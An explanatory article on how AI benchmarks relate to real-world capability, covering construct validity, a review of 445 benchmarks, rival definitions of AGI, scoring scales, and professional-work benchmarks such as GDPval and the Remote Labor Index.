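# Testing for real-world AI capability, and why the tests keep changing

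## What a test of real-world capability is supposed to show

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Researchers run different AI systems on the same tasks and compare the scores, usually the percentage of tasks each system got right. Benchmarks began as a tool for the people who build the systems, but employers, investors and governments now also use them to judge whether a system can take over jobs, speed up research or help somebody do serious harm. Benchmarks have a poor record of predicting these things. Some systems have passed tests that people took for milestones without the expected consequences, and others have had abilities that testing missed. The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* relays a similar judgement from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, that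 current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. In response, test designers keep changing the tasks, the conditions and the pass marks.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) illustrates the difficulty. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions, written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give the answers away. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% around the time the benchmark came out.

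On a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could solve questions like GPQA's to have much bigger effects on the economy and society than people saw when systems scored around 50%. He thought he might have been naive about what the questions could show. Or it might be very hard to capture long, complicated real work in any benchmark, in which case better benchmarks will keep having the same problem. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, was less troubled. He pointed to the money that investors and consumers have put into AI, and suggested that the people who saw GPQA as a sign of something big were roughly right, though wrong about what form it would take and when.

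Their disagreement is easier to follow if we distinguish capability, use and impact. Real-world capability is what a system can bring about outside the test, given realistic access, time and money. Use is what people actually have the system do. Impact is the difference that use makes compared with what would have happened without it. A capable system may go unused, and a heavily used one may have little impact if it replaces a tool that worked about as well.

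GPQA questions have four options, so a system that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 50% on average (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4). A score of 50% therefore does not show that a system knows half the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a related point about benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. A score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, because none of the five widely used benchmark set-ups it reviews has an assessment that would turn the raw score into an estimate of capability.

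### From a score to an impact

People who move from a benchmark score to a forecast about the economy usually make several inferences at once. Take a benchmark made of software bugs. The system receives a program and a report of something wrong with it, and writes a patch, that is, a change to the code. The benchmark counts the patch as correct if the program then passes a set of automatic checks. Between a high score on this benchmark and a change in the software industry stand five separate claims:

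1. The system fixed these bugs.
2. It can fix similar bugs.
3. It can do a software engineer's job.
4. Firms will use it for that job.
5. The firms will produce more software, or better software, or the same software at lower cost.

Educational testing has long dealt with arguments of this kind. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who identifies four inferences between a test and a decision. The first, scoring, is that the mark captures the performance. The second, generalization, is that the marks together reflect how the person would do across the whole domain of the test. The third, extrapolation, is that the result applies to real life, and the last is that it supports the decision. Any of them can fail while the others hold. As a medical comparison, Cook and Hatala use the blood test for prostate-specific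 antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, and because treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome.

In the software example, even the claim that the system fixed these bugs depends on the automatic checks. A patch can pass every check and still leave the bug in place for inputs the checks don't cover.

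Burnham defends the step to similar bugs most confidently. He argues that, short of outright cheating, a system that does well on a benchmark will do well on tasks of the same kind, so a high GPQA score means that the system can answer other self-contained science questions at that level. The benchmark could never measure how much this helps a working scientist. Adamczewski replied by asking what counts as similar.

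An old philosophical problem lies behind his question, and Reynolds (2026) applies it to benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Nelson Goodman observed that all the emeralds examined so far are green, but that they also fit an invented description, "grue", which covers things examined before a certain future date and found green, and things first examined later and found blue. The evidence so far fits both descriptions, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Results on the bug benchmark likewise fit "can fix bugs", "can fix bugs that come with a clear report" and "can fix bugs in well-known public programs". Testing on a thousand more bugs from the same source would not rule out any of these descriptions, but testing on a handful of vague complaints about a firm's private code might.

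A software engineer's job involves more than fixing bugs. An engineer also decides which complaints deserve attention, finds out from colleagues what the program should have done, and is responsible for the result when it goes wrong. Burnham relayed a comparison from Florian Brand, who worked on an Epoch report about benchmarks of office work, that self-contained office tasks are to an office job roughly what bug fixes and small additions are to software engineering. AI had changed how software engineers spend their days, with more delegating and less typing, but had not automated the profession. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher makes the same distinction, giving dates and probabilities for when AI will complete particular tasks from the researcher's own work well enough to use in practice, but adding that this is not a forecast of losing the job by early 2029.

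How much people use AI depends on decisions that no benchmark measures. A firm may hold back from using a system because it costs too much, because the firm's lawyers will not give outside software access to its code, or because nobody has time to reorganise the team. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites Epoch's own polling, in which people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

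Suppose the firm does hand its bugs to the system. Its output rises only if bug fixing was limiting it. If every patch waits a week for a senior engineer's approval, writing patches faster just lengthens the queue for approval.

Reynolds argues that testing each of these claims in a separate study and then combining the results often fails, in two ways. The first is that the studies sometimes examine different things. A benchmark may test a bare model on public bugs, while a firm's study covers a finished product working on private code, with an engineer checking each patch. Both reports use the term "bug fixing", but the thing tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period can all differ. Reynolds proposes comparing those five items before combining any two results.

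The other failure survives that comparison. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* whether its patch is faulty, and *Z* whether a fault remains after human review. To predict *Z* from *B* one needs

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\, P(D=d \mid B)$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible state of the patch at a given benchmark score by the probability that a fault survives review in that state and at that score, then adds up the results. A study of reviewers normally supplies only *P(Z | D)*, the probability that a fault survives review given the state of the patch, averaged over all systems. Using it in place of the full term is safe if the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether a fault survives review once the state of the patch is known. But the score may well help, because stronger systems may make subtler mistakes. The following figures, invented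 for illustration, show how much this can matter.

| Per 100 patches | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches | 40 | 10 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 38 | 6 |
| Faults that reach users | 2 | 4 |
| Faults predicted from the average catch rate | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Reviewers catch 44 of the 50 faults, or 88%. Anyone who applies that average to both systems will predict that the higher-scoring one lets through a quarter as many faults as the other. It actually lets through twice as many. Both studies accurately described the same patches.

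A firm can avoid most of this by measuring its own reviewed patches directly. Reynolds calls that replacement, because the local study makes the benchmark unnecessary for one decision without confirming its broader meaning. But the result applies only to one firm and one version of the product, so a government or an investor who wants to know about the whole industry still has to work through the chain.

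UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop it, and should explain their justifications and uncertainties whenever they use results to support claims about real-world impact. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the benchmark. One part of that larger argument is construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a score is good evidence of the quality a test is meant to measure.

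### Turing's substitution

Researchers have used tests to answer large questions about AI since the field began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced the question with a game. He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would require something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and give typed answers to an interrogator's questions. The interrogator tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

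Turing's imitation game gave him a question that an experiment could answer. Its typewritten format excluded things he considered irrelevant, such as a machine's appearance and voice, but it also excluded practical ability. Players may boast of their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, yet lose the game because it was so unlike human thought. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. So a pass was meant to count for much more than a failure. He also conceded that the original question would not go away entirely, since people would disagree about whether the game was an appropriate substitute for it.

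Later designers have also replaced broad questions with specific tests. In place of the vague question "Can AI do graduate-level science?", they used 448 questions with an answer key. Scoring answers against that key doesn't show whether a system would choose a worthwhile experiment or notice a contaminated sample. Turing thought his original question too meaningless to discuss, so nothing outside his game could show that its result was wrong. Unlike Turing's question, whether AI will take over bug fixing is a meaningful question, and what happens in practice will settle it, whatever the benchmark score was. A disappointing result outside the test can therefore lead designers to change the test.

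### Tests for systems that do not exist yet

Turing asked whether "imaginable computers" would do well in the imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. He forecast that in about fifty years a machine could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Many modern benchmarks are also meant to test future systems, which makes them harder to design.

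To find a benchmark for a current AI system, Burnham suggests taking a task that somebody might want done today and spending half a day trying to get the system to do it. If the system still fails, the failure can be the basis for a benchmark, because the designer can watch it and judge whether it matters. Designers can't observe the failures of a system that will exist in three years, so they have to guess which ones will matter.

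Test designers have to guess which tasks will still be hard for AI systems. Adamczewski intended his benchmark, MirrorCode, to be very difficult. It asks a system to rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and trying it out, without seeing its source code. AI systems could do many of the early tasks before he released the benchmark, and he concluded that designers who expect rapid progress may still underestimate it. By comparison, the GPQA benchmark lasted about two years.

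The designer must also guess which tasks will matter, and experience with people can mislead. Someone who can answer hard chemistry questions can usually do much other laboratory work, because the same training taught both. Burnham says humans roughly have this kind of carry-over, where success at one task is strong evidence of success at another, but AI systems may or may not have it. A designer who picks a milestone in advance often assumes carry-over without saying so. Chess once looked like such a milestone. Difficulty alone doesn't make a task important either. AI systems for a time had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", and people would have learned very little from a benchmark built on that quirk, even though it would have been hard.

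Epoch AI acknowledges that its list of questions involves bets. One is that many more people will use AI once it can operate ordinary computer programs quickly and reliably, though Epoch AI cannot say how fast or reliable it must be. A test designer who picks the right task may therefore still have to guess the pass mark.

The guesses can be too high or too low. Adamczewski thinks GPQA led people to expect too much. A test can also lead people to expect too little. The testers may have given the system less time or fewer tools than its later users will, or the test may require a whole job when doing a tenth of it cheaply would already change an industry. A system might also improve after the test by learning from repeated attempts at a task. If systems could do this well, a low score before release would not show the most they could do afterwards, in useful or dangerous work. Epoch looks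 for this ability by having AI systems play a long strategy game repeatedly, and by August 2026 it had seen little if any improvement from one game to the next.

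## Defining the thing to be measured, and checking that a test measures it

AI benchmarks are said to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, research ability and general intelligence. Psychologists faced this problem first, and they call such a quality a construct. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association coined the term construct validity while deciding what evidence test publishers should have to supply. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

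Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks may care only whether the people who do well turn out to be good workers. A test does need a construct when the tester says its score measures a quality that no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines.

Cronbach and Meehl work through an invented test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 (where 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none) with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The scores can help predict sweating whatever X measures. But claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. In the example, scores on X also correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's friends say he is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If X measured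 ambition, its scores should correlate with career aims and social class, but they hardly do. The case for anxiety depends on all these results together, including the weak correlations.

A benchmark for reasoning needs to be checked against other measures. If models' scores on it closely follow how many facts they know, and have little to do with how well they solve unfamiliar puzzles, it probably tests knowledge rather than reasoning.

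Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a score can misrepresent a construct. The test may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. A software benchmark does this if it includes no unclear or incomplete bug reports. Or the score may depend on something outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower a model's score, as when it solves a maths problem but loses the mark for writing the answer in the wrong format, or raise it, as when the model saw the problem during training.

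What counts as irrelevant depends on what the score is supposed to show. In Messick's example, a history test with difficult wording would underrate how much history poor readers know. But if the score is only supposed to predict performance in a job that requires both history and reading, the difficult wording belongs in the test. A firm that feeds a model's answers straight into another program likewise has good reason to care about their format.

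### Content, prediction and new settings

A test has content validity if its tasks fairly sample the domain it is supposed to cover. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Contestants work without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made from AIME questions may be a fair test of competition mathematics, but it is a poor sample of mathematics as a whole because it does little to test calculations with large numbers, on which language models have done poorly.

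A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether AI models are good for the people who talk to them. They ran ten models through 48,540 short conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and had another model judge whether the replies showed helpful behaviour and avoided harmful behaviour. In the conversations that human experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time. This is evidence that the judge marks conversations roughly as experts would, but finding out whether real people are better off after months with a high-scoring model would require assigning people to different models and following them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluations of this kind must eventually connect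 a model's behaviour to outcomes in people.

External validity usually refers to whether a result holds for other people and places. (Messick calls this generalizability, and uses "external" for a score's relations with other measures.) In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) cite a program from Epic, an American hospital software supplier, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff. The program did well in internal validation, but in hospital use it missed 67% of sepsis cases despite raising alerts for 18% of patients.

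### The review of 445 benchmarks

Complaints about the validity of AI benchmarks are common. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), reviewed about 110 studies and listed problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws. But they looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review can't show how widespread the flaws are.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened these for papers that introduced a benchmark and reported how language models did on it, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed those by hand and kept 445. For each one, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring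 and the claims its authors made.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of those that did, 47.8% used a definition that is open to dispute, often because the quality being measured, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about four in ten papers gave a widely accepted definition.

The reviewers also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks used only convenience samples, meaning datasets chosen because they were easily available, and another 27.0% used them in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This omission matters because many benchmarks are small. On a 200-question test, a model that scores 65% has answered six more questions correctly than one that scores 62%, and two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance.

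Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than a third compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

These figures describe what authors reported, which isn't quite the same as how good the benchmarks are. A benchmark can work well without a written definition, and an argument for a benchmark's validity can be wrong. Coding the papers also took judgement. When reviewers coded a random 46 of them twice, their average agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is enough to support the finding that definitions and statistics are often missing, but small differences between the percentages don't mean much. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies published without peer review, including some of those the public hears most about.

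Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose tasks that represent the whole domain, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have seen the questions in training, use statistics to compare models, study the models' errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

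Bean and colleagues demonstrate this list on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. They credit its designers with saying clearly what they were testing, writing the problems from scratch and reporting results over several runs. However, a model can fail a GSM8K problem because it misreads the text, reasons badly or makes an arithmetic mistake, and the designers published no analysis of which of these caused the failures. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

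### Effects on people

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that even much better benchmarks would measure the wrong thing, because they score what a system produces instead of what happens to the people who use it. They collected 28 cases from education, health care, software and law, and found three recurring failures.

Proxy displacement occurs when people treat something easy to measure as the thing they care about. For example, code-writing systems that do well on automatic checks have left security holes in nearly 40% of their solutions. Temporal collapse occurs when people mistake performance with AI help for lasting ability. A student may finish more exercises with a chatbot and still be unable to do them alone a month later. Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides bad results for a particular group of users or hospital.

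As a replacement, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, the change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here *C* is a list of measures such as accuracy, safety and how much the person remembers. "Before" can mean before the person started using the system, or it can mean how they perform without it at the same moment. The two comparisons can produce very different results. Suppose a student scores 50 without help in September. In December she scores 75 with an AI tutor and 55 without it. The tutor raises her December score by 20 points, but her unaided score has risen by only 5 since September. If similar students without a tutor improved by 15 over the same months, the tutor may have slowed her learning.

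The 28 cases show that a system can score well and still have bad effects, but not how often this happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered cases in which something had gone wrong. A fair estimate would need the successful deployments too. Utility also depends on who is using a system and where. Measuring it that way suits a school choosing a tutor, but a government worried about weapons needs to know what a system could help a determined stranger do, ideally before anyone tries.

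### Rival definitions of general intelligence

The broadest claims are the hardest to define. Many people want to know when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the whole range of human mental ability, but they have proposed quite different ways to tell.

In 2005 the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test. To pass, AI systems would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress in the meantime.

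*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks on two abilities and zero on another.

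A different approach is to name a share of knowledge work, say half, and to ask whether AI can automate that much of it.

Suppose a system works with text and images but can't hear, and remembers nothing from earlier sessions unless someone gives it notes. Suppose also that every office job consists of ten tasks that take equally long. In every job, the system can do six of them, such as drafting letters and checking accounts. It can't do the other four, which depend on phone calls and on knowing a project's history.

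| Definition | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|
| Can automate half of knowledge work | Passes: it can do 60% of the work |
| Scores 100% on the ten abilities | Fails: without hearing or long-term memory it can reach 80% at most |
| Can do the jobs people are paid for | Fails: it can't do a single office job from start to finish |

If the system could instead do all ten tasks in six jobs out of ten, and none in the other four, it would still cover 60% of the work, but it could do most office jobs. If its developers added hearing and memory, it might reach 100% on the ten abilities and still fail Nilsson's test, because jobs such as plumbing and nursing require hands.

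Each definition also leaves something for the tester to decide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the approach based on human abilities and finds it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it. It also leaves open whether tests designed for people measure the same properties in machines. The notes in the example illustrate this problem, since a person who looks something up in a notebook hasn't remembered it, but the difference between memory and a file is less obvious for software. The equal weights are also a choice. Somebody who thought memory mattered more than hearing could give it more weight, which could change a system's total even though the system stayed the same.

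The share of knowledge work depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages. Nilsson's test is closest to what most people want to know, but someone has to decide what counts as doing a job "acceptably", and an employer, a customer and a trade union may disagree.

### The criterion problem

Researchers establish predictive validity by comparing test scores with the outcome the test is supposed to predict, which psychologists call the criterion. AI systems that don't exist yet have no outcomes to compare, so researchers can only check a test against the weaker systems people already use and assume that the relation they find will hold for stronger ones.

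That assumption can fail badly even in a simple case. Suppose a benchmark measures how often a system gets a single step right, while the job that matters has ten steps and all ten must succeed. If the steps are equally hard and independent, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of finishing the job is the benchmark score raised to the tenth power. A system that scores 40% finishes 0.01% of jobs, and one that scores 60% finishes 0.6%. A researcher who drew a straight line through those two results would predict that a system scoring 99% would finish fewer than 2% of jobs, when it would actually finish 90%.

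In this example the researcher could fix the mistake by working out how the steps combine. Real work rarely follows such a simple rule, and stronger systems may fail for new reasons. A weak system fails to fix a bug because it can't write the code, while a strong one might write excellent code for something the customer never wanted. A benchmark that reliably detected the first problem could miss the second entirely.

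Testers sometimes have to do without comparing scores to a criterion, for instance because the samples are small or the scores fall in a narrow range. Both problems are common in AI, where only a few leading systems exist at a time and many of them score alike. In such cases, Messick recommends putting more weight on the other evidence, especially on whether the test measures its construct and whether that construct matters for the outcome. For an AI benchmark, this would mean studying why systems succeed and fail, and asking whether the same causes will still apply to better systems. The advice is sensible, but this evidence is less useful to a forecaster than a track record would be.

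Even where outcomes exist, they can mislead. A company's revenue from AI, for example, also depends on its prices and marketing. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a test can come to have more authority than the criterion it was first judged by. The Binet scale, an early intelligence test, first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look at the child's personality or study habits, or at what might have distorted the teachers' judgement, rather than conclude that the test had failed.

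When a system scores well but disappoints in practice, an AI researcher could likewise say that the firms are using it badly, and sometimes that will be true. But psychologists could overrule the teachers because they had other evidence about what the test measured, and nearly half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no such evidence.

### Scores without a unit

Even a valid benchmark may not show how much better one system is than another. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 80% are both 20 points, but their practical value can differ greatly. The table below compares the same ten-step job with a problem that the system can attempt ten times independently and needs to solve only once.

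| Score on a single step or attempt | Chance that all ten steps succeed | Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 99.99% |
| 80% | 10.7% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |

For a firm that wants to automate a ten-step procedure, the rise from 60% to 80% matters far more than the one from 40% to 60%. Neither rise matters much to a mathematician looking for a proof that software can check, or to a burglar trying doors, because the system was already good enough for them at 40%.

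Equal differences in benchmark percentages don't always represent equal differences in ability, unlike years on a calendar, which are all the same length. Designers can widen or narrow the gap between two systems by adding harder or easier questions. The order of the systems is more robust. If one model beats another on a broad range of maths questions, it is probably better at maths, though nobody can say by how much.

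Researchers have tried to construct better scales. One common method, item response theory, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates the chance *P* that a system answers a question correctly from the system's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The number *a* describes how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, going from 40% to 60% takes 0.81 units of ability and going from 60% to 80% takes 0.98, about a fifth more. That difference depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Another curve could put the systems in the same order and fit the scores about as well, but change the sizes of the gaps between them.

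Ratings based on contests, like those in chess, have a meaningful unit, the odds of winning. But those odds describe only the contest, so a model that is ten times as likely to win a maths competition isn't necessarily ten times as good at maths.

Another candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, often half, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Hours are a good unit for the length of a task, with a true zero and equal intervals, but that doesn't make them the right unit for capability. Suppose a new version of a system raises the time horizon from five hours to twelve. Measured in hours, this is a bigger improvement than all earlier AI research produced, since that research raised the time horizon from zero to five. Measured in doublings, it is the same improvement as going from five minutes to twelve.

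The choice of scale can therefore decide whether AI progress seems to be speeding up. If the best score on a benchmark goes from 40% to 60% to 80% in successive years, progress looks steady. A plot of finished ten-step jobs would instead show nearly all the improvement in the second year. A future theory of machine intelligence might provide a natural unit, as physics eventually did for temperature. Until then, people who need to know how much better a system has become can count something that matters for their purpose, such as jobs finished or cases of sepsis caught, though the answer won't carry over to everything else the system does.

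## Choosing the tasks

Suppose a manager asks an analyst to find out why customers are leaving. The analyst has to work out which customers the manager is worried about, and may find out that last spring's figures are wrong only by chatting to a colleague. If the report leads the firm to drop the wrong product, the analyst will hear about it. To turn this job into a benchmark task, a designer will name the customers and the period, supply correct figures, and ask for a short report that somebody can mark. This lets different AI systems attempt the same task, but it also removes much of what made the job hard to delegate.

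Benchmark tasks usually have to be precisely specified, self-contained, short and cheap to grade. Epoch AI says this is because people want to run tests automatically, quickly and often, which restricts designers to clean tasks with a definite end.

Precise instructions remove uncertainty about what a task requires. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of putting some of it back. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and its prompts normally give the full context of a task. For one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Part of its usual score therefore depended on the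 prompt writer supplying that context.

Making a task self-contained removes other people and the knowledge workers pick up on the job. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced workers know but have never written down), personal data, a firm's own software or communication between people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that a worker can normally go back to a client with questions and a first draft. A system taking one of these tests gets one prompt and submits one set of files.

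Tests that need quick, cheap grading tend to leave out the later consequences of the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected projects mainly from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. It started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ruled out 21. Some involved physical labour, such as local photography. Others involved work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors don't see, because graders couldn't easily judge it on a web-based platform. The final collection covers 23 categories. These exclusions were reasonable, but they favour work whose quality is visible in the finished file over work that can be judged only after months of use.

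Tests of AI research have the same bias. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* acknowledges that its test environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. (METR is a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own.)

Older benchmarks were narrower still. Researchers at Epoch AI have suggested that the benchmarks' designers underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, people working on language models tended not to think the models might do economically useful work. They had little reason to pay for realistic tests, so they may have deliberately chosen simple, cheap substitutes. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham recalled that even around 2019 it wasn't clear that benchmark scores correlated with anything.

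Designers who do expect useful systems still choose self-contained tasks, which that history can't explain. A better explanation is that these tasks take less time and money to build. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and several hours' work for human experts. The article recommends dropping one of these features at a time and accepts that the resulting benchmarks will be slower and more expensive to build. Dropping the text-only restriction can be enough to make an easy task hard for AI systems. Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%, though limited trials suggested people could do it in well under half an hour.

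### Three benchmarks of paid work

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency, could be classed as digital. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval does not test their physical tasks, which can make up as much as 40% of an occupation by the same weighting.

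Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a price list and international standards that the AI system has to look up. Other experts in the occupation compared the system's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and typically spent over an hour on each comparison. Graders could sometimes recognize a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, where graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

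*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The benchmark comes from Mercor, a company that makes tests and training data for AI. Each task takes place in a simulated workplace that contains duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. A lawyer's task might be to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, when the same folders also contain other countries' privacy laws. An AI model grades the answer against a list of specific facts. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to compare software tools, a system passes a task only if it meets every item on the list, so a nearly complete answer fails.

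For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues mostly bought work that freelancers had already done for clients, paying an average of $41 a sample. The projects include animating a set of earbuds, arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments and drawing up interior designs for a flat. Graders compare the system's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would have accepted the system's version. The best system in the first tests produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

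| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals, drawing on their own work | Professionals, with revisions to make the tasks harder | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Inputs | Prompt and any necessary files | Prompt and a workspace with many irrelevant files | Client's brief and necessary files |
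| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the work with a professional's | AI model checks a list of criteria | People judge whether a client would accept the work |
| Top score at release | 47.6% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham, and stronger models have appeared since. Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. Mercor runs that leaderboard separately from OpenAI, so the difference between 74% and 79.9% may not be due to better models.

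The percentages also mean different things. On GDPval, a system whose work was indistinguishable from a professional's would win about as often as it lost, so it would score about 50% plus half the share of ties. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%, which is above the roughly 57% such a system would score with the same share of ties. On the Remote Labor Index, a system that matched the freelancer every time would score 100%.

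### Why GDPval filled up first

Systems did much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, but clutter can't explain the gap, because both benchmarks supply only the information a task needs. Of the three, only APEX-Agents uses cluttered folders, and its scores fall between those of the other two.

Length is a more likely cause. Within GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. The kind of output matters too. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or some text, while most Remote Labor Index projects end in images, video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI systems generally handle less well. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that many take people so long because they involve a lot of fiddly details.

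The early failures were rarely close to succeeding. Burnham described a system that was asked to draw the Superman logo and produced an unrecognisable blob. But the systems also had poor tools. In one set-up, they had to use weaker substitutes for Photoshop and a standard engineering design program, which would not run. The first tests may also have limited systems to one hour per project and provided little of the relevant software. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers installed more software and allowed much more time, so the original conditions don't explain most of the failures.

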